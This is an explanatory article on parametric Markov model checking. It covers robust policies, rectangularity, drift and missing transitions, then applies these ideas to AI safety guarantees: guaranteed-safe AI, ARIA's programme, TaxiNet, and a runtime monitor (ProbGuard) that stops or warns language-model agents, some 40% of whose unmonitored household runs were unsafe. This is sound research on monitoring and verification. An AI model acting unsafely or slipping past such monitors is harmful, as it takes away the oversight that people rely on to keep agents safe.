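Junges and colleagues use the first order in their angelic verification problem and call a policy that satisfies the second a robust strategy. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) write in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* that earlier synthesis methods map regions to policies, which relies on someone being able to measure the parameters during operation and look up the right policy. If nobody can, only the second order supports a guarantee.

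Splitting a region makes it easy to switch from one order to the other by accident. For the two-action machine, the game over the whole range of y gives 0.0164, because the parameter player moves after seeing the action. Splitting the range at 0.9 gives 0.0110 for both halves, but the safe action is B in the lower half and A in the upper half. The two checks therefore prove that every y has a policy that meets the limit of 0.015, but not that one policy does so for every y. Junges and colleagues point out that robust strategies are not compositional in this sense, because one may exist for each of two regions even when none exists for their union.

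To certify a single policy, one can fix it first, which turns the pMDP into a pMC, and then apply parameter lifting and region splitting as usual. When a guarantee for a single policy is based on sampled parameter values, the policy must also be fixed first if the model checker would otherwise pick a new one for each sample.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. The limit holds for every y as long as the policy picks A with a probability p between 0.13 and 0.87. One can also treat p as a parameter, but one that the operator controls. Junges, Katoen and colleagues use this idea in a game of rock-paper-scissors, where the parameters are a player's probabilities of choosing each move and the MDP's actions are the opponent's moves. The player, who would be easy to beat without randomising, uses the same probabilities whatever the opponent has secretly picked.

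### Rectangularity

In a robust MDP, each action has a set of possible transition distributions instead of one, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst case. An interval MDP is the special case in which lower and upper bounds on each transition probability define these sets. Most algorithms for robust MDPs assume rectangularity, which means that the distribution at one state or state-action pair does not restrict the possible distributions at others. The stricter version requires this independence between all state-action pairs, while the weaker version requires it only between states, so the distributions for different actions at one state may depend on a common unknown.

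The stricter version makes it possible to compute the worst case state by state. If V(s) is the crash probability from state s and U(s,a) is the set of distributions for action a, then

V(s) = min over a of [ max over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ].

The inner maximum is fast to compute because it involves only one action at one state. Parameter lifting is fast for the same reason, since it gives each state its own copies of the parameters.

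The drawback is that the analysis includes environments that cannot exist. Junges, Katoen and colleagues give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. In an interval model, the bias may change with the memory state of the agent that flips it, though a real coin's bias does not depend on the agent's memory.

For the two-action machine, the stricter version lets A and B both recover with probability 0.85, so every policy has a worst case of 0.0164 and the coin appears to make no difference. The weaker version keeps the link between A and B at the fault state, so it gives the correct value of 0.0110 for the coin.

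The weaker version still omits links between states. Suppose a job passes through two fault states that share y, and must recover at both. Using A at the first and B at the second succeeds with probability y(1.8−y), which is at least 0.8075. If y could differ between the states, the lowest probability would be 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The mixed policy protects against an unknown y because one action does well when the other does badly, but a rectangular model leaves out this connection.

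As with lifting, an upper bound on the crash probability stays valid without these links. But dropping them can lead to a poor choice of policy, because it hides the advantage of hedging between actions.

### Memory and computational difficulty

In the lifted game, each player has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Robust policies for the original pMDP may need to randomise, as in the coin example, and may also need memory, because the history of a run can be evidence about the parameters.

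Suppose the operator of the two-action machine can first try A twenty times on a test bench, without risk, and then uses A for the whole job if at least 18 attempts succeed and B otherwise. The worst crash probability over the range of y is then about 0.0113, so a deterministic policy now meets the limit of 0.015. If y can only be 0.85 or 0.95, the worst case is 0.0099, which is lower than the coin's, the lowest of any policy that ignores the test results.

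Arming and colleagues make this connection between memory and learning precise by translating a pMDP into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state. Each POMDP state consists of an original state, which the agent can see, and a hidden parameter value. The parameter value never changes during a run, so the agent can gradually infer it. Their method assumes a known probability distribution over the parameter values and maximises the average probability of reaching the target. A policy that maximises this average may still do badly at an unlikely value, so it does not give a worst-case guarantee.

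Computing the best achievable probability in a POMDP is undecidable in general, and so is approximating it. The translation produces only POMDPs whose hidden part stays fixed, so this result does not by itself prove that robust policies are uncomputable. The problem is decidable for policies without memory. There are finitely many deterministic ones, and each gives a pMC to verify. For randomised ones, the question is whether there are action probabilities that work for all parameter values. This is a statement about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide in principle, but it falls outside the existential theory of the reals because it combines "there is" with "for all".

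Jansen and colleagues also describe a link in the opposite direction. Finding a POMDP policy with a fixed amount of memory is equivalent to feasibility in a pMC whose parameters are the policy's probabilities, so parameter synthesis tools can also search for such policies.

More is known about policies chosen after the parameters. Refuting the claim that every instantiation has a safe policy requires parameter values at which all policies fail. Junges, Katoen and colleagues prove that deciding whether such values exist is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even for strict bounds. Refuting the claim that every policy is safe everywhere requires only one policy that fails at some parameter values. For strict bounds, *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that deciding whether such a policy and values exist is equivalent to the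 corresponding problem for chains, so the operator's choices don't make the problem harder in this sense.

Junges, Katoen and colleagues prove that feasibility for pMDPs with a fixed number of parameters is in NP. This is a weaker result than for chains, where the problem is known to be solvable in polynomial time. Jansen and colleagues listed the exact complexity for pMDPs as open in 2022.

### Checking components separately

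Systems with several components quickly become too large to analyse as a whole. Three components with 100 states each can have a million combined states. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) avoids building the combined model by using assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks each component under an assumption about the others. Its automata are pMDPs with labelled actions, and components that share an action label take that action together.

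Their introductory example has a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver, all with parametric reliability. The goal is to prove that a message arrives with probability at least 0.7 throughout a region. Three smaller checks suffice:

1. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
2. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
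3. If the message is broadcast with probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

Each statement must hold at every instantiation in the region. The first two together prove that the sender and channel broadcast with probability at least 0.8, and all three together prove the goal.

Mertens and colleagues describe this as the first such framework for parametric Markov models. It also covers expected costs and several requirements at once. Another rule derives the whole system's monotonicity from that of its components.

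When components share a parameter, compositional proofs can lose precision in the same way as lifting, because each check may assume a different worst-case value for that parameter. Splitting the region helps because the intermediate bounds, such as 0.1 and 0.8, can then differ between pieces.

### Deadlines in continuous time

The models so far measure time in steps, but a requirement may set a deadline in hours. Markov automata combine an MDP's choices with random waiting times. If a state has rate λ, the probability of leaving it within time t is 1−e^(−λt). In *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026) allow parameters in both the rates and the probabilities, and bound the probability of reaching a target before a deadline.

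They divide time into short steps of length δ, which turns the automaton into a pMDP, and then apply parameter lifting. Because lifting cannot handle the exponential function directly, they replace it with polynomials that are slightly too high or too low. The larger error comes from the time steps, since the discrete model allows at most one timed event per step. For a highest rate of λ and a deadline t, this error is at most

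1 − e^(−λt)·(1+λδ)^(t/δ),

which is the probability that at least one step contains two or more events when they occur at rate λ. With two events per hour, a deadline of three hours and steps of 0.01 hours, the error can be as high as 0.058, far too much to prove a limit of 0.02. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 18,000 steps. Splitting the parameter region does not reduce this error, so the tool has to recognise when it needs shorter steps instead.

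For a fixed error, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the rate, and the measured times fit this pattern. On one model, a check with an error of 0.001 took 0.12 seconds for rates between 1 and 2 and 12.5 seconds for rates between 19 and 20. With an error of 0.0001, the second check took 124 seconds. PRISM-PSY, an older tool that needs no time steps but cannot analyse Markov automata, was faster on two continuous-time chains. It decided 99.9% of the region in 67 seconds on the first and 20 seconds on the second, while the new method had decided 73% and 89% after 15 minutes.

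The experimental results can also depend a lot on who makes the choices. In a model of a polling system, the probability that the first queue fills up within three time units must be at most 0.55. This requirement holds for every policy on 20% of the parameter region, and for at least one policy on 90%. Van de Glind and colleagues call the second result "robust", but they note that for partitioning it is the same as plain feasibility. The safe policy may differ from one parameter value to the next, so there may be no single policy that works on 90% of the region.

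## Errors that a range of probabilities does not cover

A region check varies the probabilities on a model's transitions but keeps the same states and transitions. In the model of the machine, for example, a crash can happen only after a fault. If the real machine can crash in some other way, the guarantee may fail even if the fault and recovery probabilities are exactly right.

### A missing transition

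Suppose the real machine can also crash straight from work, with probability e per visit, and finishes correspondingly less often. The equation for the work state becomes w = xf + e, and the crash probability is

(x(1−y) + e) / (1−xy).

At the nominal values this is (0.01 + e)/0.91, which exceeds the guarantee's limit of 0.02 once e is above 0.0082, or about one direct crash for every twelve faults.

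No range for x and y reveals this, because every model in the region has e = 0. More data on x and y doesn't help either. An engineer who provokes faults on a test bench and counts recoveries will find y close to 0.9 and never see a direct crash.

Whether operating data would reveal the problem depends on how crashes are classified. With e = 0.01, a thousand visits to the work state produce an average of 100 faults and 10 direct crashes. If direct crashes are logged as faults without recovery, the estimates are x = 0.11 and y = 90/110, and the original formula gives the correct crash probability of 0.0220. If the engineer excludes the ten crashes as power failures, the estimates stay near 0.1 and 0.9, and the formula gives about 0.011.

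Making e a parameter fixes this, but it can use up much of the margin. If x, y and e may all be off by the same amount, the joint tolerance falls from 0.033 to 0.0067. With the earlier confidence limits (x at most 0.120, y at least 0.866), which gave a crash probability of at most 0.0180, the guarantee holds only if e is at most 0.0018. Those limits came from a log of 1,000 visits to the work state. Even if none of those visits ended in a direct crash, the log would show only that e is below 0.0030, with 95% confidence. Showing that e is at most 0.0018 with the same confidence would take more than 1,600 visits without a direct crash.

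A large model has too many absent transitions to give each one a parameter, but they can be ranked by estimated effect using the visit counts used for derivatives. The effect of a small new transition is roughly its probability, times the expected visits to the state it leaves, times the difference in crash probability between the new successor and the one it replaces. If a direct crash replaces finishing, the multiplier on the new transition's probability is 1.099 × 1, about nine times the derivative with respect to x. If a fault lasts an extra step instead of ending in recovery, the multiplier is only 0.011. These estimates need no further model checking, but the method covers only transitions between states already in the model.

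### An assumption that proves harmless

The model also gives the machine the same probability of recovering from every fault, however many it has had. Suppose the real machine instead recovers from its first fault with probability 0.9 and never recovers from a later one. It then crashes in its first fault with probability 0.01 and in its second with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total probability of a crash is 0.019, so the guarantee still holds.

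To test less extreme cases, the model has to remember whether a fault has already happened. In the following version, h records this, z is the probability of recovering from later faults, and e is the probability of a direct crash:

```
dtmc

const double x;
const double y;
const double z;
const double e;

module machine
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  h : [0..1] init 0;
  [] s=0       -> x : (s'=1) + e : (s'=3) + (1-x-e) : (s'=2);
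  [] s=1 & h=0 -> y : (s'=0)&(h'=1) + (1-y) : (s'=3);
  [] s=1 & h=1 -> z : (s'=0) + (1-z) : (s'=3);
  [] s>=2      -> true;
endmodule
```

With e = 0 and nominal x and y, the crash probability lies between 0.010 and 0.019 for every z from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore does not rest on the assumption that later recoveries are as likely as the first. Other structural assumptions can be tested in the same way, each with its own parameter and everything else at its nominal value:

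| Assumption | Parameter that relaxes it | The guarantee holds for |
|---|---|---|
| no crash without a fault | chance of a direct crash | values up to 0.0082 |
| later recoveries are as likely as the first | chance of a later recovery | every value |
| a recovered machine faults no more often than before | chance of a fault after a recovery | values up to 0.555 |
| every finished job is a success | share of finished jobs that are really failures | values up to 0.0091 |

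The guarantee depends heavily on the first and last assumptions, so an engineer with limited time should look for evidence about direct crashes and bad finished jobs before studying repeated faults.

Testing one assumption at a time can overstate the margin, as it does for ordinary parameters. If z can take any value, the joint tolerance for x and y drops from 0.033 to 0.0026. If later recoveries never work, a direct crash probability of 0.001 breaks the guarantee, although on its own it would raise the overall crash probability only to 0.0121. The structural parameters therefore belong in the same region check as the ordinary parameters.

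### Probabilities that change during a run

A parametric Markov chain holds each parameter constant throughout a run, but a real machine may fault more often as it warms up. Whether a verified region covers such drift depends on how the tool verified the region.

A single lifting check, without splitting, does cover it if the transition probabilities are affine in each parameter, meaning that they change linearly when one parameter varies and the others stay fixed, as x, 1−x and xy do. Let V(s) be the highest crash probability from state s in the lifted model. At every corner of the box, the average of V over the next states is at most V(s), because V(s) already allows for the worst corner. The distribution at any other point of the box is a weighted average of the corner distributions. For example, if x ranges from 0.07 to 0.13, the distribution at x = 0.09 is two thirds of the one at 0.07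 plus one third of the one at 0.13. With several parameters, each corner's weight is the product of the weights for the individual parameters. The inequality Σ P_v(s,t)·V(t) ≤ V(s) therefore holds for every v in the box.

The earlier induction on the number of steps, which confirmed the machine's bound of 0.0191, therefore works here too. It allows v to change from step to step and even to depend on the history of the run.

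Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019) prove more generally, in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, that letting transition probabilities depend on the time and on everything that has happened so far, instead of keeping them constant, does not change the lowest or highest probability of ever reaching a target, or the lowest or highest expected time to reach it. This result requires that the set of permitted transition probabilities is closed and convex, and that the choice at one state does not restrict the choice at another. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) cites it to justify studying only constant probabilities.

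The equality does not hold for every property. Suppose a device that is off switches on with probability p each minute, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and always switches off again a minute later. Starting from off, it is on after exactly two minutes with probability (1−p)p, which is at most 0.25. If p can change from 0.3 to 0.6 after the first minute, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For properties like this, the backward recursion of de Cooman and colleagues gives bounds that allow for drift. Its running time grows linearly with the number of steps, whereas trying every combination of extreme probabilities generally takes exponential time.

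Since the values may depend on history, the box 0.87 ≤ y ≤ 0.93 also covers a machine that recovers less often after each fault, as long as y stays in that range. It does not cover a machine that never recovers from a second fault. Extending the range of y down to 0 would not help, because the check would then apply y = 0 to the first fault too and give a crash probability of at least 0.1. The model needs the extra variable h to distinguish the first fault from the second.

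### Why a proof by splitting may not cover drift

The earlier chain for p(1−p)q reaches its target with probability at most 0.175 if p is constant, but up to 0.294 if p may differ between the two states that use it. Heck and colleagues proved the 0.2 limit by dividing the range of p, from 0.3 to 0.6, into four pieces. Their proof covers runs in which p varies within one piece, but not runs in which p moves from one piece to another.

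The same can happen without shared parameters. The machine is safe at x = 0.15, y = 0.95, where its crash probability is 0.0087, and at x = 0.05, y = 0.82, where it is 0.0094. If it starts at work with the first pair of values and then switches between the pairs at every step, it is always at work when x is 0.15 and always in a fault when y is 0.82, so its crash probability is 0.031. The machine would then violate the limit even if both pairs lay in accepting boxes on a map of the parameter space.

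Overlapping pieces can fix this if the drift is small. Suppose p moves by at most 0.02 during a run. The pieces 0.30–0.40, 0.38–0.46, 0.44–0.51, 0.49–0.56 and 0.54–0.60 overlap by 0.02, so all the values p takes in one run fall within a single piece. All five pass a lifting check for the limit of 0.2, so one more piece than before is enough to cover the drift. The limit holds for any drift up to 0.069.

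Even without splits, a bound may not cover drift in p. With the big-step transformation, a single check gives 0.175 for this chain, but merging the transitions assumes that p is the same in both steps, and p(1−p) is not affine in p. Someone who wants a bound that covers drift should therefore lift the original chain, before any transitions are merged. Solution functions also assume constant parameters.

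### When a transition may not exist

If nobody knows whether a transition exists, the range of its probability has to include zero. Standard parameter lifting then doesn't apply to the whole region, because it requires the region to be graph-preserving. Junges and colleagues cut the region into pieces and, in each piece, delete the transitions whose probability is zero. For a chain with transition probabilities p, 1−p, q and 1−q, the square in which p and q run from 0 to 1 becomes nine pieces: the interior, four edges and four corners. According to Heck and colleagues, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and standard lifting is unsuitable for some of them because they exclude their boundaries. For the machine with e from 0 to 0.008, the pieces are e = 0 and 0 < e ≤ 0.008, but generalized lifting can handle the whole range without dividing it.

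The range for e can safely include zero, because the crash probability changes smoothly as e approaches it. With other transitions, the crash probability can jump when the transition's probability reaches zero. Suppose the machine stays switched on after finishing its job and can then crash with probability d at each step. The crash probability is 0.0110 if d is zero, but the machine is certain to crash eventually if d is positive, however small. A trap is a set of states that the machine can never leave. The jump occurs because the finished state is a trap only when d is exactly zero.

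Measurements cannot show that d is exactly zero, so they cannot support a guarantee without a time limit here. A time limit removes the jump, because the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. If d is one in a million, the machine has a probability of about 0.012 of crashing within 1,000 steps.

Traps can also make a bound too loose. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the chain reaches its target with probability 1 for every p from 0 to 1. The interval chain allows a trap that no single value of p can produce, so the lifted bounds on that probability are 0 and 1. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the trap, and both bounds become 1.

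Some uncertainties are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an alarm is connected to the shutdown switch. Generalized lifting can represent each one with a parameter that is either 0 or 1, so ten such questions give 1,024 possible models. One check can often settle several of these models at once. In the power controller test described earlier, 90 of the 128 boxes each covered more than one controller.

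### Events nobody thought of

An analyst can add a parameter only for a transition or state that someone has thought of. To cover unforeseen events, the model can include a transition to the crash state, with probability e per step, from every state in which the job is still under way (in the machine, the work and fault states). This treats every unforeseen event as a crash, which is pessimistic but requires no description of the event. At the nominal values, the machine's guarantee holds for e up to 0.0074.

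A credible value for e is hard to find. If unforeseen events only take probability away from the modelled transitions, the true crash probability is at most the modelled one plus the chance that such an event occurs during a run. The machine's modelled crash probability is 0.0090 below the limit. About 330 runs without an unforeseen event would show, with 95% confidence, that such events occur in fewer than 0.9% of runs, provided that the runs are independent and future conditions resemble past ones. For a limit of one crash in a million runs, the same argument would require about three million runs. If none of those runs ended in a crash, they would establish the limit without a model.

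## Testing the world model behind an AI safety bound

When millions of test runs would be too dangerous or too slow, a safety guarantee has to come from a model. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems such guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testers can find failures but may miss serious ones, so safety-critical AI systems also need a quantitative bound on the risk of harm, with evidence that outsiders can check.

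### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the machine example, the Markov chain is the world model, "crash probability at most 0.02" is the specification, and a model checker is the verifier.

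Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators, to models that experts have fully audited or that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure (level 9 of 10) and a proof short enough for people to read (level 10). An exact region check would reach level 9. The two rankings are separate, so a sound proof based on a poor world model is still little evidence about the real world.

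The world model should represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability distribution can describe, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system also allows a set of world models, or a distribution over them, in place of a single model.

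A region of parameter values is a set of world models, and a probability distribution over the parameters is a distribution over world models. Parametric model checking therefore fits the definition, but this is an inference, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose the method. They mention a probabilistic temporal logic, of the kind PRISM uses for properties, only as a language for specifications.

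### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research in this area through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. The original plan was to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's verification tools, and to demonstrate the results in domains such as energy grids.

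ARIA has since changed much of that plan. It said in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that it had stopped the machine-learning part because it expected general frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway. That part's £18 million went to the verification tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, although existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The applications now focus on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

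The current programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, does not mention parametric model checking either, but it lists Markov processes among the existing modelling languages. Ammann aims to extend verification to "imprecise probabilistic models" and wants tools that help people audit the assumptions behind a guarantee by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A region check does something similar. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a University of Kent project on the quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs.

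The move to cybersecurity probably makes parametric methods less useful to the programme for now, because a proof that a piece of code never writes outside its memory contains no probabilities to vary. These methods are better suited to guarantees about a power grid or a supply chain, which usually involve probabilities.

### From a single bound to a region

Applied to a safety bound, the methods in the earlier sections amount to a five-step procedure:

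1. Name the probabilities that the bound rests on, and record whether each one comes from data, from an expert or from convenience. The list should include transitions that the model leaves out and events that it treats as independent.
2. Replace these probabilities with parameters. Two states should share a parameter only if there is a reason to think that their probabilities are equal.
3. Compute the tolerance of each parameter alone and of all of them together. In a large model, derivatives can help to choose which parameters to vary.
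4. Compare the resulting region with the data. The confidence intervals have to fit inside it, and the data have to come from the conditions in which the system will operate.
5. Report the region with the guarantee, along with the confidence level and whether the proof allows the parameters to drift during a run.

If the AI system makes decisions, the report should also state whether a single policy meets the bound at all parameter values or whether the policy may depend on those values.

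A reader can check a safety bound against new evidence if the bound is stated with the range of probabilities for which it holds. Suppose the claim is that the crash probability is below one in a million as long as the machine faults in at most 0.14% of runs and fails to recover from at most 0.07% of faults. An engineer can compare those two limits with a fault log, which would be impossible if the claim gave only the crash probability.

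### The data behind a one-in-a-million bound

Those two figures are for a safer version of the machine, which faults with probability 0.001 and misses a recovery with probability 0.0005. Its crash probability is about 0.0000005, half the limit of one in a million, so either the fault probability or the missed-recovery probability could roughly double on its own. If both grow by the same proportion, each can grow by about 41%, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.

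To estimate a probability p to within a relative error d with 95% confidence, the normal approximation requires about

n = 1.96² · (1−p) / (p·d²)

trials. For the missed recoveries, p is 0.0005 and d is 0.413, which gives about 45,000 observed faults. At one fault per thousand runs, that takes some 45 million ordinary runs. Even this is optimistic, because so many faults would produce only about 22 missed recoveries, and exact confidence limits are wider than the approximation when events are so few. With exact limits, the number rises to about 64,000 faults.

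As with the original machine, counting crashes directly would take less data. About 12 million ordinary runs would establish the limit with 95% confidence if they produced the expected six crashes.

The model becomes useful if engineers can provoke faults on a test bench. They then need about 64,000 provoked faults and 32,000 ordinary runs. Ordinary runs are probably cheaper, so it makes sense to do more of them. About 425,000 would establish the fault probability to within 10%, which leaves more of the margin for missed recoveries and reduces the number of provoked faults needed to about 22,000.

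Most of this saving disappears if the machine might also crash without a fault. A one-in-two-million chance of such a crash per run is enough to break the limit, and ruling that out by observation takes about six million runs without one.

The bench tests also assume that real faults are no harder to recover from than provoked ones. But some real faults may have a cause, such as a power failure, that also disables the recovery system. If more than about one fault in 2,000 is of this kind, the crash probability exceeds the limit. The bench tests would never reveal this if the engineers provoke faults in some other way.

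Very small bounds often come from multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards that are assumed to be independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n. Their combined failure rate is at most 1/n² if they fail independently, but it can be as high as 1/n if a single cause can disable both.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring an AI system in operation for signs that its world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. A monitor on the machine could detect a doubling in the rate of faults within tens of thousands of runs, but not a doubling in the rate of missed recoveries, which happen about once in two million runs.

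### A neural network that steers an aircraft

An experimental Boeing system for keeping aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway shows how the procedure works with real data. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed the complete system by replacing the camera and the network in their model with a table of error rates.

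The model divides the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often the network reported each band. For example, 7,035 images showed an aircraft heading straight. The network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right, so the transition probabilities are 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead, and a simple model of the aircraft determines its next position.

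The specification limits the probability of leaving the taxiway or of turning more than 35 degrees. PRISM computed such a probability for a horizon of 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran FACT, which computes confidence intervals for properties, on a version of the model in which every estimated probability was a parameter. FACT could not get beyond a horizon of four steps in two hours. They do not report trying parameter lifting, which needs no formula and might have handled longer horizons.

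The first two moves are simple enough to analyse by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and turns too far within two moves with probability 0.0098. About 95% of this probability comes from one sequence of errors. The network reads the straight heading as left, so the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of the centre line and heading right, but the network reads it as on the line and heading left, so the controller steers right again.

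Suppose the limit for these two moves is 2%, a figure chosen here only for illustration. If the three misreadings in this sequence become more common by the same percentage and everything else stays the same, the limit holds up to an increase of 27%:

| Misreading | Images | Estimate | Sampling error (95%) | Highest value in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight heading read as left | 2,139 of 7,035 | 0.304 | ±4% | 0.386 |
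| right of centre read as on the line | 1,119 of 3,304 | 0.339 | ±5% | 0.430 |
| right heading read as left | 211 of 1,972 | 0.107 | ±13% | 0.136 |

The sampling errors all fit inside the region, so there are enough images. The conditions in which they were taken are a bigger problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet results separately for bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network misread the heading as left in 4% of bright scenes and 54% of dark ones, counting only the four readings in the table.

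A value of 0.54 is far outside the region. On its own, it would raise the two-move probability to 1.7%, still within the limit. But the probabilities of the other two misreadings could then each rise by only about 8% before breaking the limit, and the sampling error for one of them is 13%. Darkness may well make those misreadings more common too.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images and a representative sample from it. More images from the same mixture of light and dark would narrow the confidence intervals but would not show what happens on a dark taxiway. The guarantee should therefore specify the lighting or give a separate region for each lighting condition.

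The analysis with FACT also ignored transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the error would add about 0.01 percentage points to the two-move probability, so the omission is harmless for this property.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong and takes another picture. About 82% of the images passed. Using the error rates for those images reduces the two-move probability from 1.0% to 0.4%. However, the model treats successive images as independent. If the system rejects one image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too, so the risk of having to abort may be higher than the model predicts.

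### Language-model agents as Markov chains

Modelling an AI agent as a Markov chain requires deciding what counts as a state. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) model agents that use a language model to carry out household tasks in a simulator. Experts write a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each possible combination of answers is a state. Wang and Wei estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often the agent moved from one state to another in 30 recorded runs per task.

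PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
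| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor reduces unsafe behaviour, but Wang and Wei do not claim that 30 runs certify the model. They calculate that estimating the probabilities of such properties to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household tasks. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable for deciding when to warn an agent, but it is far too large for proving that a probability is below one in a million.

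With so few runs, many possible transitions never occur in the data. Wang and Wei avoid giving them probability zero by adding one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If the agent visited a state 30 times and there are four possible next states, a transition that never happened gets a probability of 1/34, or 2.9%. Adding 0.1 instead of one would lower that probability to 0.3%, so a safety bound that depends on this transition would mainly reflect the choice of constant. Treating the probability as a parameter is more informative, because 30 visits without the transition show only that its probability is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

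Wang and Wei also applied the monitor to a self-driving system, where the conditions describe speed, traffic lights and nearby vehicles. The chain stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and adding one to every count would have required an impractical number of runs to certify the model. They therefore used the plain frequencies, which give any transition missing from the data a probability of zero. That is a reasonable compromise for an early-warning system, but a safety bound computed this way would exclude the unobserved events that matter most.

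The chain assumes that the agent's next step depends only on the current answers to the yes-or-no questions, but a language model also responds to everything earlier in its prompt. More runs would not fix a poor choice of states. Wang and Wei call this a primary threat to the validity of their results and say their statistical guarantees do not cover it. One could test the assumption by adding a question about the past, such as whether an earlier attempt failed, and checking whether the probabilities change.

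The chain also describes one agent in one set of circumstances. Its data come from runs recorded before deployment, so it does not describe how the agent behaves after the monitor has warned it. A bound for the monitored agent would need runs with the monitor switched on. A new version of the language model or a different prompt could change the probabilities.

### Can anyone model an open world?

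Taxiways and simulated kitchens are narrow settings, and Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees are out of reach for AI systems that act in the wider world. Dickson's reasons are that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, no software could obtain accurate enough models and data about initial conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks the necessary models of biology would take something like a thousand years of progress. He supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

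Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience and that engineering disciplines have their own formal models. He also pointed out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they do not have to verify arbitrary ones. His aim is to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI, a much narrower goal than proving that an AI system will always behave safely.

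Other commenters were not convinced. One accepted that a programmer can prove what a program itself will do, but asked how anyone could prove that a series of innocent-looking requests from it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of everything the program might affect. Another argued that there is no general way to derive the behavior of everyday materials from fundamental physics, because scientists connect the two with approximations that work only for particular cases and often rely on measurements.

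The argument about physics matters less than the one about side effects. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Omohundro's answer works best where engineers control the whole system, because they can then limit what it can affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection by suggesting that the guarantee include the model's own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. But with 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, the model could fail with probability 0.001, a thousand times the one-in-a-million limit from before. Meeting that limit would require an ε of about one in a billion, and it is hard to see what data could support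 that number. They also suggest deploying the system for a shorter time before verifying it again, which reduces n but not ε.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner needs accurate predictions only about the outcomes its plan depends on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every harmful outcome, including side effects that the planner ignores. The planner's model may also be impossible for people to audit.

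Their third reply is more convincing. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who disagrees with an assumption can then change it and check whether the bound still holds, as with the lighting on the taxiway.

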